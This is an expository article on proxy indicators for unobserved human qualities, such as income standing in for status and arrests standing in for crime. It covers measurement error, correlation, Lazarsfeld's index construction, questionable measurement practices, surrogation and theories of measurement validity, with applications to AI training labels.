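# Proxy indicators for unobserved human qualities in social science and AI data

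## What a proxy indicator is and why human qualities need one

A proxy indicator is something observable that people record in place of a quality they cannot observe. For example, psychologists and sociologists who study socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, often record a person's income and treat it as their status. Similarly, survey answers stand in for happiness, test scores for understanding, and arrests for crime. Social science could hardly do without proxies, and neither could the many AI systems trained on records about people.

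A *construct* is a human quality as a researcher has defined it, such as life satisfaction defined as a person's overall judgement of their own life. An *indicator* is anything observable that we take as a sign of the construct, such as a person's answer when asked to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10. An indicator becomes a *proxy* when someone uses it in place of the construct in an analysis, a dataset or a decision. *Operationalisation* is the step from the construct to a recorded number or category. For example, a researcher might define "education" as completed years of schooling and record 12 for someone who completed 12 years.

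Human qualities need proxies partly because no instrument measures them directly and partly because people disagree about what they are. Physicists share a definition of mass, but Lauderdale (2022) points out in *Pragmatic Social Measurement*, a draft textbook, that concepts such as social class, ideology and poverty have no such settled meaning, so a social scientist often has to define the concept and work out how to measure it at the same time. Other proxies are used only for convenience. A household's wealth is a definite sum that an accountant could add up, but the value of the house is much easier to find.

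### Height and income

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, set income beside a far easier case, a person's height. Call the true height h and suppose someone measures it several times. The nth reading is

h_n = h + e_n

where e_n is the error in that reading, from a tilted ruler, perhaps, or a coarse scale. If the errors are random and average out to zero, the mean of the readings closes in on h as the readings pile up. With a typical error of 1 cm per reading, the mean of 100 independent readings has a typical error of 0.1 cm.

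Even measuring height requires some assumptions. Someone has to decide whether to include shoes, and sitting height may be more useful for a wheelchair user. Errors also don't always average out. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Anyone who used those profiles to compare men's and women's heights would overestimate the gap, however many profiles they collected. This is *differential error*, which differs systematically between groups or depends on another variable under study. But a sceptic can still find out how large the exaggeration is by measuring some of the daters.

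Using income as a proxy for status requires further assumptions. The simplest version assumes that status equals income and that recorded income equals true income. Under these assumptions, the figure on a person's payslip equals their status.

Either assumption can fail without the other. The records failed in the British benefits system Universal Credit, which totalled the wages that reached a claimant's account within a rolling one-month period. In an example from Human Rights Watch, two monthly salaries of £1,000 paid on 30 March and 29 April could therefore count as a monthly income of £2,000. Better bookkeeping or averaging over a year would fix that error. Neither would help with Jacobs and Wallach's example of an artist with great wealth and a low income. Ten years of flawless tax returns would measure the artist's income precisely, but the estimate of status would still be just as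 wrong.

A line of algebra shows why. Put income and status on a common scale, and suppose each income reading has an independent random error with variance σ² (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). If we take the mean of N readings as a measure of status, its expected squared error is

σ²/N + (i − s)²

More readings shrink the first term but not the second, which does not depend on N. The link between status (s) and income (i) also need not be s = i. Jacobs and Wallach give two alternatives, i = 4s² and a version in which income scatters randomly around status. Income data alone cannot show which link is right, because the data never include s.

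The s in these equations is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model assumes underlies the indicators. The *measurement model* is the set of assumptions that link s to the indicators and their errors. The one here is very short, but a researcher who uses income as a proxy for status has adopted some version of it, whether or not they write it down.

A proxy can lack reliability or construct validity. *Reliability* is how far repeated measurement of an unchanged quality gives the same result. Some American school districts score teachers with value-added models, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. One such model gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers seldom change that much, so the difference probably came from error in the score. *Construct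 validity* is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. It is a matter of degree, and researchers look for several kinds of evidence, such as whether a new score agrees with established measures of the same construct. Carefully recorded income is fairly reliable but only partly valid as a measure of status, partly because a respected artist may earn little.

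### What a correlation of 0.4 means

Researchers usually report the match between two measures as a *correlation*, r, a number from −1 to 1 that gives the strength and direction of their straight-line relation. Height and weight have a positive correlation because taller people tend to weigh more.

In Karl Pearson's 1896 data, the heights of fathers and sons had a correlation of r = 0.40. A straight-line prediction from the fathers' heights therefore accounts for 16% (0.40²) of the variance in the sons' heights. It reduces the typical error in centimetres by only about 8%, to √(1 − 0.16) ≈ 92% of the error from guessing the average height for every son.

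Another translation uses pairs of people. Pick two fathers at random: how often does the taller one have the taller son? For two quantities that follow bell curves jointly, the probability is 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, works this out as 63% for Pearson's fathers and sons, where a coin toss would give 50%, and tabulates other values:

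| r | Share of variance (r²) | Chance that the person higher on one quantity is higher on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 86% |

A constant error in a proxy does not change r. If everybody overstated their height by exactly 5 cm, stated and true height would still correlate perfectly. A more awkward problem is that nobody can calculate a correlation with an unobserved quality, so a published r for a status measure is a correlation between that measure and some other indicator, and both may have the same fault. Jacobs and Wallach expect that two scores for the risk of reoffending would agree rather well if both relied on arrests, and the agreement would hide the difference between arrests and crimes.

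### How the assumption disappears

Writing "status = income" is acceptable as long as people remember that it is an assumption. A paper's methods section may explain that income serves as a proxy for status, but the results section may then label the income column "SES" (socioeconomic status), and the conclusion may describe the effects of status on health. Someone who cites only the conclusion repeats the claim about status without the assumption behind it.

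*Studying Socioeconomic Status* (Antonoplis, 2022) reviewed 152 psychology articles from 2000 to 2019 and found that about four in five gave no theoretical definition of socioeconomic status (SES). The articles used 147 different ways of measuring it, from family income to the sum of both parents' education. Different measures can give opposite results. In the 2016 American presidential election, people with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, while people with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. People with higher incomes also reported less stress, while people with more education reported more. If income and education each count as SES, then high SES both raised and lowered the Trump vote. Antonoplis would instead report an effect of income or of education, without making a claim about SES.

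*Choice of measure matters*, a study of middle-aged adults, supports the same conclusion. It linked household income to all six psychosocial resources it examined, but linked education and occupation to them less consistently. Income can still be useful as a proxy. Jacobs and Wallach expect it to look plausible in most cases and to reproduce the known link between low status and poor health, with exceptions such as students from wealthy families, who have little income but good access to healthcare.

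People have long mistaken indicators for the qualities they stand for. Alfred Binet devised his intelligence test to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help, and he regarded the result as a rough diagnostic summary. Lauderdale recounts that other researchers soon took such scores for a real attribute on which they could rank people. In a 1955 paper that is still the classic treatment, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that the case for a measure of an unobservable quality has to rest on a whole pattern of relationships with other things. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), a position paper, applies the same concern to AI. It recommends that evaluators debate what a concept means separately from whether a test measures it, partly so that people with other kinds of expertise can join the debate about meaning.

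### Three uses of one proxy

How much the gap between income and status matters depends on what someone does with the number.

Suppose a health researcher wants to know whether people of low status fall ill more often. In a sample of 50,000, a few misclassified artists will do little damage, provided that the errors aren't strongly related to illness. The errors for students from wealthy families are related to illness, so they blur the pattern, but only a great many such students would reverse it. In studies of a whole population, a proxy with a modest correlation can be good enough to show the direction of a relationship.

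*Deciding about one person* requires a much stronger proxy. Gardner and Neufeld (2013), in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, calculated how often a person's standing on one measure carries over to another. At r = 0.5, which psychologists by convention call a large effect, a third of the people in the top half on one measure fall in the bottom half on the other. Even at 0.9 the figure is 14%. A university that gives bursaries to students with low incomes will therefore give some to the children of rich parents. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describe how institutions turn people into rows of a table, find patterns that fit the aggregate, and then take a "leap of faith" that each individual will follow them. The leap can be defensible, because the university has to choose somehow, and over thousands of applicants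 an income rule may do better than a lottery. But that argument supports the scheme as a whole and does little to justify the decision to an applicant whom the rule gets wrong.

A proxy can also serve as *a goal to be maximised*, and a good correlation with the underlying quality then offers little protection against raising the proxy alone. For example, a council might promise to raise the status of poor families and pay its contractors according to the families' income next year. A contractor could do well by steering seventeen-year-olds out of school and into full-time jobs, which would raise income but reduce education and the prospect of a better occupation. The earlier correlation between income and status would not reveal this risk, because it came from people whom nobody was pushing to raise one at the expense of the other. Lauderdale makes a similar argument about exams. If teachers'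 rewards depend on test scores, teachers have reason to shift their effort towards the tested skills. A test that measures those skills more precisely, without covering any others, strengthens that incentive, so greater reliability can make matters worse here even though it is useful in population research.

### Proxies as labels

Many AI systems learn from a proxy. A developer supplies examples that each pair information about a person with a recorded outcome, called the *label*. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are close to the labels. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, has millions or billions of parameters (Dell and Rambachan, 2026, *The Measurement Revolution*). After training, the developer can run the model on people whose outcome nobody knows yet.

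This kind of training reduces the distance between prediction and label, whatever the label is. The Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a study that is meant to measure new crimes but uses a new arrest as its outcome. If police patrol some groups more heavily than others, arrests will overstate those groups' share of crime. This is *label bias*, a systematic difference between the label and the quality that the model is meant to predict. A model that predicted every arrest correctly would have a perfect accuracy score and still reproduce the whole difference. Developers who train a model on medical costs to find patients in need are treating cost as need, just as the psychologist who writes "status = income" treats income as status.

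AI has made proxies very easy to produce. A researcher can ask a language model to draft a dozen scoring rules for "economic policy uncertainty", each defining it slightly differently, and apply them all to a huge archive of newspaper articles. The hard part used to be finding any measure that worked at scale. Dell and Rambachan argue that it is now choosing among many plausible measures, which can lead to different conclusions. They want researchers to check a measure against explicit criteria instead of arguing informally that it is reasonable. In their view, deciding which scoring rule answers the research question still requires theory and knowledge of the setting.

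## How researchers choose indicators and the shortcuts they take

The best-known guide to choosing indicators comes from Paul Lazarsfeld, a sociologist who helped establish survey research in the United States. His essay on turning concepts into indices, translated into Spanish as *De los conceptos a los índices empíricos*, describes four steps. A researcher forms an initial image of a quality, divides it into dimensions, chooses indicators for each dimension, and combines the indicators into a single score called an *index*.

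### From an image to an index

The idea of an unobserved quality usually begins with a difference that someone wants to explain. For example, two firms in identical conditions can perform very differently, and people came to call whatever made the difference "management". At this stage the idea is too vague for a researcher to say whether a foreman belongs to management.

Researchers make a concept more definite by dividing it into dimensions. Whether a team of factory workers is more efficient when it works fast and spoils many pieces or works slowly and spoils few depends partly on the product, so Lazarsfeld separates speed, quality and the return on the equipment. Researchers can find dimensions by thinking about the concept or by seeing which observations tend to go together. There can be many of them. One study of an aircraft factory split management into nineteen components, including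 good communication between ranks and the absence of quarrels within the group.

Lazarsfeld uses an example from the philosopher William James to explain how researchers choose indicators. We call people prudent because they insure their property, spread their risks and think before they act. But a prudent person need not do all of these things, and people in a religious boarding school have little reason to buy insurance or place a bet. A researcher there would need other signs of prudence. Lazarsfeld concludes that the connection between an indicator and a quality is a matter of probability. Prudent people are more likely than others to buy insurance, but some don't, and some reckless people do.

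Income has the same weakness when used as a sign of professional competence. Judged by income alone, almost every businessman would seem more competent than the most eminent scientists. The number of patients a doctor cures is also a sign of competence, but the chances of a cure differ between specialties. Lazarsfeld recommends using many indicators because each has its own faults.

Combining several indicators can classify people more accurately than using one. If each indicator is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three indicators is right 78% of the time, and among nine, 90% of the time. These gains depend on the errors being independent. Nine questions about insurance would all misjudge a prudent person who distrusts insurance companies, and adding a tenth would not help.

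Not every property needs an indicator. Marradi (2015), in *Indicadores*, criticises the almost universal belief that all general and theoretically important properties do, and the habit of confusing indicators with operational definitions. For example, completed years of school can serve as an operational definition of schooling, but they become an indicator if a researcher treats them as a sign of intelligence.

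The last step is to combine the indicators. With six dimensions and ten indicators for each, a researcher has sixty pieces of information about every person. A committee that awards scholarships has to merge them all because it needs one overall judgement of each candidate. Someone who wants to know which kind of intelligence matters most for school marks would keep the six dimensions separate. Either way, the researcher has to decide how much each indicator counts. Adding up the answers is also a decision, because it gives every item the same weight.

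Researchers also face difficulty in deciding what belongs in the index. For example, a low crime rate could be part of a town's "integration", meaning roughly how closely its residents are bound together, or a separate thing that tends to accompany it. If researchers include crime in the index, they can no longer learn much by asking whether integrated towns have less crime, because the answer is partly true by definition. Lazarsfeld would allow the crime rate as a substitute when better data are missing, but only after validation studies have shown that it correlates closely with the other indicators. Researchers also have to account for other things that change the crime rate, or use enough indicators to outweigh the error from any one of them.

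### Two questions for American professors

Lazarsfeld tested how much the choice of indicators matters in a survey of American professors, published with Wagner Thielens as *The Academic Mind* in 1958. He wanted to know how McCarthyism, the campaign against suspected communists associated with Senator Joseph McCarthy, had affected academic freedom. According to The Harvard Crimson, the pollster Elmo Roper and the National Opinion Research Center conducted lengthy interviews with 2,500 social scientists in 1955. Tiede (2022) recounts in *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind* that the survey showed widespread apprehension among them.

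Conservative professors had less to fear, so the researchers needed a way to identify them. They asked for opinions on a list of rights and prohibitions, most of them specific to university life, and built an index of conservatism from the answers. They could instead have asked for reactions to typically conservative texts or recorded which magazines each professor read. Lazarsfeld then compared the index with other measures from the same interviews, including whether professors thought students should be allowed to form a socialist youth group and whether they would let students invite Owen Lattimore, an expert on East Asia who had come under official investigation.

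Almost the same number of professors gave the illiberal answer on the socialist group (355) as on Lattimore (342), but many of them were different people. On these two questions, 124 professors were illiberal about Lattimore and liberal about the socialist group, while 152 gave the opposite combination of answers.

These figures are slightly inconsistent. Subtracting 124 from 342 leaves 218 professors who were illiberal on both questions, but subtracting 152 from 355 leaves 203. This is probably because some professors gave no clear answer to one of the questions, though a misprint is possible. Lazarsfeld also gives a smaller percentage for the 355 (14%) than for the 342 (15%). Neither problem changes the main result. If the counts are right, at most 203 professors were illiberal on both questions, fewer than the 276 who were illiberal on one and liberal on the other. The two answers are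 still clearly related, since chance alone would have produced an overlap of only about 50 among the survey's 2,451 respondents.

Some professors explained their answers. A few opposed inviting Lattimore because they personally resented him, and others because they believed universities should bar anyone an investigating committee had accused. Some would have welcomed Lattimore but opposed a socialist group, either because they disliked all campus political organisations or because they feared it would help subversives infiltrate higher education. Each question therefore measured other attitudes as well as conservatism.

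Lazarsfeld then used a third question, about whether the administration should put the university's reputation or its teachers' rights first if a colleague was accused of subversive activities. Fewer than half of the conservatives put teachers' rights first, compared with more than two-thirds of the most tolerant professors. The two student questions classified many professors differently, but this pattern was practically the same whichever one he used to define a conservative.

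A fuller example from the same survey concerns the "eminence" of professors. Lazarsfeld built one index from productivity, such as having written a book or read a paper at a conference, and another mainly from honours, such as holding office in a professional society. Each sorted the professors into high, middle and low eminence. For 36% of the 2,414 professors with complete information, the two indices gave different results. He then used each index in turn to study who had become a full professor:

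| Age, and index used | High eminence | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, productivity | 15% | 7% | 2% |
| Under 40, honours | 18% | 6% | 2% |
| 41 to 50, productivity | 63% | 39% | 24% |
| 41 to 50, honours | 65% | 28% | 22% |
| Over 50, productivity | 87% | 65% | 45% |
| Over 50, honours | 88% | 73% | 44% |

With either index, older and more eminent professors were more often full professors, and age mattered more than eminence. The two indexes gave strikingly similar results, partly because they overlapped. A doctorate counted towards honours, and the dissertation written for it counted towards productivity. The results were less similar in the middle column. Among moderately eminent professors in their forties, one index put the share of full professors at 39% and the other at 28%, a substantial difference for a researcher who studied only that group.

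### When one index can replace another

Two reasonable sets of items for the same concept will usually be related and show the same relationships with outside variables, though they will class some people differently. Lazarsfeld called this the *interchangeability of indices*. Harvey (2012), in *Researching the Real World*, gives the example of a survey that could ask people which party they normally vote for or which party they voted for last time. Perhaps 30% name a right-wing party in answer to one question and 28% to the other, so some people must have answered differently. Both questions could still show the same gap between men and women.

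A simple measurement model explains why this happens. Let q be the quality, x₁ and x₂ two indices of it, and y an outside variable, all on a common scale with a variance of 1:

x₁ = a₁q + e₁

x₂ = a₂q + e₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the correlations of the two indices with the quality, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors. If the errors are unrelated to q, to y and to each other, then

correlation of x₁ with x₂ = a₁ × a₂

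correlation of x₁ with y = a₁ × (correlation of q with y)

correlation of x₂ with y = a₂ × (correlation of q with y)

Suppose both indices correlate with the quality at 0.7. They then correlate with each other at only 0.49, and about a third of the people in the top half on one index fall in the bottom half on the other. But if the quality correlates with y at 0.5, both indices correlate with y at 0.35, so they lead to the same conclusion about the population, although both understate the relationship. Lazarsfeld recognised this problem and regarded interchangeability as a sign that the methods of his day were deficient, because no index gave a "pure" classification.

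Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, objects that the rule has no theoretical basis and rests only on cases where it happened to work. The algebra partly answers this objection by giving a reason to expect the result, but only if the two indices are about equally good and their errors are unrelated to y. The Lattimore question may well break the second condition. A professor who thinks an accusation is enough to bar a speaker may, for the same reason, care less about the rights of an accused colleague, in which case part of the "error" in the Lattimore question would be related to the outcome.

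Harvey also finds the argument circular. When an indicator behaves differently from the rest, the argument's defenders can declare it unsound and leave it out, so the remaining indicators will agree. This seems a fair criticism of how people can use the rule, though researchers can guard against this by choosing the indicators before looking at their correlations with the outcome.

Harvey's most serious objection is that the rule assumes a single underlying quality. In 2003 he criticised a proposed national survey of British students whose pilot version averaged responses to nine statements about teaching into one score from one to five. If teaching has several dimensions, a brilliant lecturer who never returns essays can get the same average as a dull one who returns them promptly. Harvey also doubted that any prospective student would choose a course because it scored 1.5 rather than 1.8.

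The rule can fail badly for socioeconomic status, since income and education had opposite relationships with the 2016 Trump vote. Similar doubts apply to a long dispute about whether social origins now matter less for children's education. Bukodi and colleagues, whom Harvey quotes, suspect that researchers have often assumed any measure of social origins would give much the same result. They propose treating parents' class, status and education separately.

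Where the assumptions hold, interchangeability is a good defence of using proxies to study populations, but not of using them to sort individuals. If a university had used the Lattimore question to decide which professors to distrust, asking about the socialist group instead would have reversed its verdict on at least 276 of them. Lazarsfeld accepted the misclassification only because he wanted to find relationships between variables.

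### Indicators that reflect a quality and indicators that make it up

The equations above assume that the quality affects the indicators. Statisticians call such indicators *reflective*. For example, an extraverted person tends to talk a lot and enjoy parties, and the trait is supposed to explain why these habits go together. With *formative* indicators, the direction is reversed, and the indicators make up the quality:

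q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where the w's are weights. Some models add an error term for whatever the indicators leave out. A count of stressful life events is a standard example. Losing a job, getting divorced and being bereaved all add to the total, but no underlying "stressfulness" caused all three.

This distinction changes what counts as a good set of items. Reflective items should correlate with one another because they share a cause. If three items each correlate with extraversion at 0.7, they should correlate with one another at about 0.49, and an item that correlates with none of the others is suspect. Formative items need not correlate. Bereavement may be unrelated to losing a job, but a researcher who dropped it for that reason would miss the stress it causes. *Conventional Wisdom on Measurement* (1991), by Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox, argues that the usual advice to select items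 that agree with one another does not apply when the items make up the construct.

Reflective items are also easier to replace than formative ones. A researcher can swap one question about parties for another and still measure extraversion, more or less, but taking income out of a formative index of socioeconomic status changes what "status" means in that index. This may be why Lazarsfeld's rule works better for attitudes than for social origins.

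One way to judge whether indicators make up a quality or result from it is to imagine changing one thing at a time. If someone's income doubles while their education stays the same, most people would say that their status has risen, but they wouldn't say that a rise in status had given someone a degree. This suggests that income and education are formative indicators of status. Depression is a harder case. Many psychologists treat sleeplessness and fatigue as signs of an underlying depression, but sleeplessness can also cause fatigue directly. Correlations alone may not show which account is right, because different causal arrangements can produce the same correlations. The choice also depends partly on what a researcher thinks a psychological quality is, and theories of validity disagree about that.

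### Shortcuts

Lazarsfeld's four steps are slow to follow, and researchers often skip some. In *Measurement Schmeasurement*, Flake and Fried (2020) use the term *questionable measurement practices* for decisions that raise doubts about the validity of a study's measures. The term covers ignorance, careless reporting, and deliberate misrepresentation. If a paper omits details of its measurements, a reader usually can't tell which of these explains the omission.

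One shortcut is to make up a scale for a single study. Sometimes researchers have no alternative, because nobody has measured the construct before. But researchers who quickly write a few plausible questions usually haven't worked out the construct's dimensions, and nobody has checked the questions against anything else. This shortcut seems to be common. In a review of emotion research cited by Flake and Fried, Aaron Weidman, Conor Steckler and Jessica Tracy (2017) coded 356 instances of measurement and found no reference to earlier research or a systematic development process in 69% of them.

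Adam Barry and colleagues (2014) reviewed 967 articles from seven journals on health education and behaviour. Depending on the journal, between 40% and 93% of the articles gave no evidence that their measures were valid. Neither review shows that the measures were bad. "How angry do you feel right now?" may be a good question even if its author cites no source, and some of the missing evidence may exist in other papers. But missing evidence is at least a warning sign. Flake and Fried point to studies of common measures in social and personality psychology, in which the measures with less published evidence tended to do worse when researchers tested them on new data.

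Researchers also keep creating new scales. In *Psychological Measures Aren't Toothbrushes* (2023), Malte Elson and colleagues complained that psychologists treat measures like toothbrushes, which nobody wants to share. In *A Fragmented Field* (2025), Farid Anvari and colleagues used the American Psychological Association's records of tests to show that new constructs and measures keep appearing in large numbers and that researchers seldom reuse most of them. This makes findings hard to combine. If fifty studies of one construct use forty scales, two studies may disagree because of differences in the people, the treatment or the questions. Some variety is still useful, because a finding that appears with several measures is less likely to depend on the faults of one.

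### Relying on internal consistency

Many researchers report one check, *internal consistency*, which is how far the items on a scale agree with one another. They usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha. Jessica Flake, Jolynn Pek and Eric Hehman (2017), in *Construct Validation in Social and Personality Research*, reviewed articles in a leading psychology journal and found that the articles often gave alpha as their only evidence for a scale.

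For k items with an average correlation of r between them, standardised alpha is

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81, and many researchers regard anything above 0.7 as acceptable. But alpha doesn't take into account what the items mean, so a scale can pass even if it measures two unrelated things. For example, a ten-item scale might have five questions about anxiety and five about political interest, with items correlating at 0.6 within each group and not at all between the groups. Of the 45 pairs of items, 20 correlate at 0.6 and 25 at zero, so the average correlation is 0.27 and alpha is 0.78. A researcher who looked only at alpha could publish the total score as a measure of a single quality, such as "civic worry".

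High agreement may also come from asking nearly the same question several times. Answers to "I am happy", "I feel happy" and "I am a happy person" will agree very well, but the three items cover little more than one would. Someone who chooses items to raise alpha therefore has a reason to make the scale narrower.

Ian Hussey and Sean Hughes (2020), in *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, tested how much researchers miss when they check only a scale's internal consistency. They had data from 144,496 experimental sessions, covering 15 questionnaires that contained 26 scales. By internal consistency alone, 88% of the scales looked good. Hussey and Hughes then added three checks: whether people gave similar answers when they retook the test immediately, whether the items grouped together as the scale's designers intended, and whether the scale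 worked the same way across ages and for men and women. Only 4% of the scales passed all four checks.

The 4% figure is probably too harsh a judgment of the questionnaires. Eunike Wetzel and Brent Roberts replied that the statistical models did not match what many of the scales were designed to measure, and that a simple pass or fail was a poor way to judge whether a scale works alike in different groups. A broad trait such as extraversion has several facets, so its items may not fit a model with a single common factor. But alpha is still not a sufficient test, because a scale can have a good alpha and still work differently for men and women, which matters a great deal when comparing them.

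### Borrowed names and dropped items

Two scales with the same name may measure different things. Psychologists use the term *jingle fallacy* for the assumption that scales with the same name must measure the same thing, and *jangle fallacy* for the assumption that scales with different names must measure different things.

For example, Eiko Fried's *The 52 Symptoms of Major Depression* (2017) compared seven common depression scales and found 52 different symptoms among them. 12% of the symptoms appeared in all seven scales, and 40% appeared in only one. The average overlap between scales was 0.36, on an index where 0 means no shared symptoms and 1 means identical content.

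A scale's content matters especially in trials of treatments. The usual 17-item version of the Hamilton scale, which clinicians have long used to rate depression, has three items on insomnia worth up to six of its 52 points. A sedating drug could therefore lower a patient's score by improving sleep without improving mood. Better sleep would be a real benefit, but a paper that reported only "reduced depression" would mislead readers about what had improved. Different depression scales can still agree fairly well about who is severely depressed, because symptoms often occur together. Lazarsfeld's rule may therefore hold for a broad comparison of patients but fail for a drug that affects one symptom more than the rest.

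Researchers can also change a scale while keeping its name. They may shorten a questionnaire to save time, or drop an item that confused people in a new country. Both can be sensible, but the remaining items may cover less of the construct, and evidence for the full version does not necessarily apply to the shorter one.

Dropping items after seeing the results is more worrying. Flake and Fried calculate that a ten-item questionnaire allows 1,023 different sum scores, since each item can be included or left out (2¹⁰ combinations, minus the empty one). Few researchers would try them all, but trying even a few and reporting the best can make a chance result look like a finding. With a conventional 5% risk of a false positive in each test, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The risk from twenty versions of one scale is lower, though still above 5%, because scores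 that share most of their items are far from independent.

This kind of flexibility is a problem in research on technology and wellbeing. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), in a passage that Flake and Fried quote, complained that researchers pick and choose within and between questionnaires, which makes the constructs "more of an accessory for publication than a guide for analyses". Researchers can remove most of the temptation by writing down the scoring rule before seeing the data. The rule may still be a poor one, but the results won't have influenced it.

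### Using whatever the data already hold

The most common shortcut may be to start with an existing dataset and look for a column that resembles the construct. Lazarsfeld did this to some extent. He wanted to include success as a teacher in his measures of eminence, but the survey had no information on it. In his results, 45% of the least productive professors over 50 were full professors, and he thought many of them had been promoted for excellent teaching. His productivity index ranked these people lowest for eminence because it included no data on their teaching.

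Researchers have good reasons to use existing records. They are cheap and often cover millions of people, including some who have died and can no longer be surveyed. But researchers may gradually narrow the concept they are studying to what the records measure. For example, a team that wants to study need but has data only on bills may begin to describe people with high bills as people in need. Developers of AI systems face the same temptation when they look for training labels.

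Flake and Fried propose six questions whose answers would expose most of these shortcuts. What is the construct? Why did the researchers choose this measure? What exactly was the measure? How did they turn the answers into a score? Did they modify the scale? Did they create the measure for this study? Flake and Fried acknowledge that honest answers don't make a measure valid. Reviewers may still disagree about the best way to measure depression, but they can at least discuss what the researchers actually did.

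### Coming to treat the measure as the quality

Some of these mistakes may involve *surrogation* as well as haste. Accounting researchers use this term for the tendency to lose sight of a quality and treat its measure as the quality itself. A hotel manager might start using a guest survey to learn about satisfaction and end up thinking that satisfaction is whatever the survey records. Unlike someone who deliberately games the survey knowing that guests are no happier, this manager may sincerely believe that they are.

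In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal it represents. Participants in their experiment played managers whose firm used performance measures to represent its strategy. Those paid on several measures of a strategic goal were less prone to surrogation than those paid on only one, probably because imperfect measures sometimes give conflicting results, which reminds people that none of them is the goal. In a further experiment, reported in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they found less surrogation among participants who had helped select the strategy.

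These experiments briefly put people in the role of managers, so they are weak evidence about how often researchers do the same thing. But researchers can face similar conditions. An analyst who downloads a dataset with a column labelled "wellbeing" did not choose the questions, did not hear the arguments about what wellbeing means, and often has only that one measure.

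## When an indicator counts as a measure: the rival accounts

Philosophers and psychologists have argued for about a century over what makes a score a measure of a quality, rather than something that merely tends to accompany it. Their answers lead to different verdicts on the same questionnaire. For example, a hotel manager who thinks that satisfaction is whatever the guest survey records is right on one view of measurement but mistaken on most others.

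One such questionnaire is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985. People rate how much they agree with each of five statements about their life, from 1 to 7, and the ratings add up to a score between 5 and 35. Suppose Ana scores 26. What would have to be true for 26 to be a measurement of her satisfaction with life?

### The score as the definition

The American physicist Percy Bridgman gave the simplest answer in 1927: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). On this view, the length of a table is what you get by laying a ruler along it in the prescribed way. Ana's life satisfaction is what you get by giving her the five statements and adding up her ratings, so her score of 26 is her satisfaction by definition.

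This view, *operationalism*, grew out of Bridgman's reading of special relativity, as Suppe (1998) explains in *Bridgman, Percy William (1882–1961)*. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, until Einstein asked how anyone would establish it. The idea appealed for a similar reason to psychologists who distrusted vague talk about inner states. If two of them disagree about whether Ana is satisfied, an operational definition gives them a way to settle it.

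The trouble is that the score can no longer be wrong. If Ana misreads a statement and scores 26 instead of 31, a strict operationalist cannot call 26 too low. A milder version defines her satisfaction as the average score she would get over many independent repetitions. Psychologists call this average the true score, T, and write the observed score as

X = T + E

where E is the error. Misreading a statement once now counts as error. But if Ana always adds four points to please the interviewer, her average includes those four points, and so does T. The average of E is zero by definition, however much she exaggerates. Denny Borsboom, in the dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, points out that every test then measures its own true score perfectly, and that each test defines a separate quality. A ten-item scale of life satisfaction could never contradict the five-item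 one, because the two would have different subjects.

An operationalist can observe that two tests give similar results, but has no grounds for saying they measure the same thing. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. The match is meaningless unless a concept connects the two readings.

One reply is that Bridgman never meant the formula so strictly. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, in an extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, wrote that it "cannot be taken literally", though he also complained that nobody had found an equally explicit replacement. The formula survives as a sensible rule for reporting, under which a researcher writes "scored 26 on the Satisfaction with Life Scale" and claims nothing more. Antonoplis similarly advises reporting an effect of income without mentioning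 status. The rule is hard to follow because few people care about the scores for their own sake.

### A place in a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wanted to let psychologists give a construct more meaning than a single indicator provides, while still limiting what they could claim. They noted that a theorist who studies hunger will not accept "hours since feeding" as its meaning, because that ignores how much energy the animal has used. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, the system of laws that connects it to other constructs and to things people can observe.

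For Ana's scale, the network might include the claims that satisfied people seem satisfied to their friends and are less likely to die by suicide. It might also include the claim that the scale agrees better with other questionnaires that ask people to judge their lives than with questionnaires about mood. If the data fit these claims, researchers have some reason to read a score of 26 as satisfaction.

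The absence of a correlation can be evidence too. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure either academic ambition or proneness to anxiety. If the scores are also unrelated to social class and career aims, ambition becomes a less likely explanation.

This account explains how measurement can begin when nobody has a correct answer to compare with. People first judged heat by touch. They took the mercury thermometer seriously because it roughly agreed with touch, but its readings were far more regular, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. A theory of moving molecules later explained why it worked, and we now trust the thermometer over touch. Likewise, people could first accept a life-satisfaction scale because it roughly agrees with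 friends' impressions, and later use it to correct those impressions.

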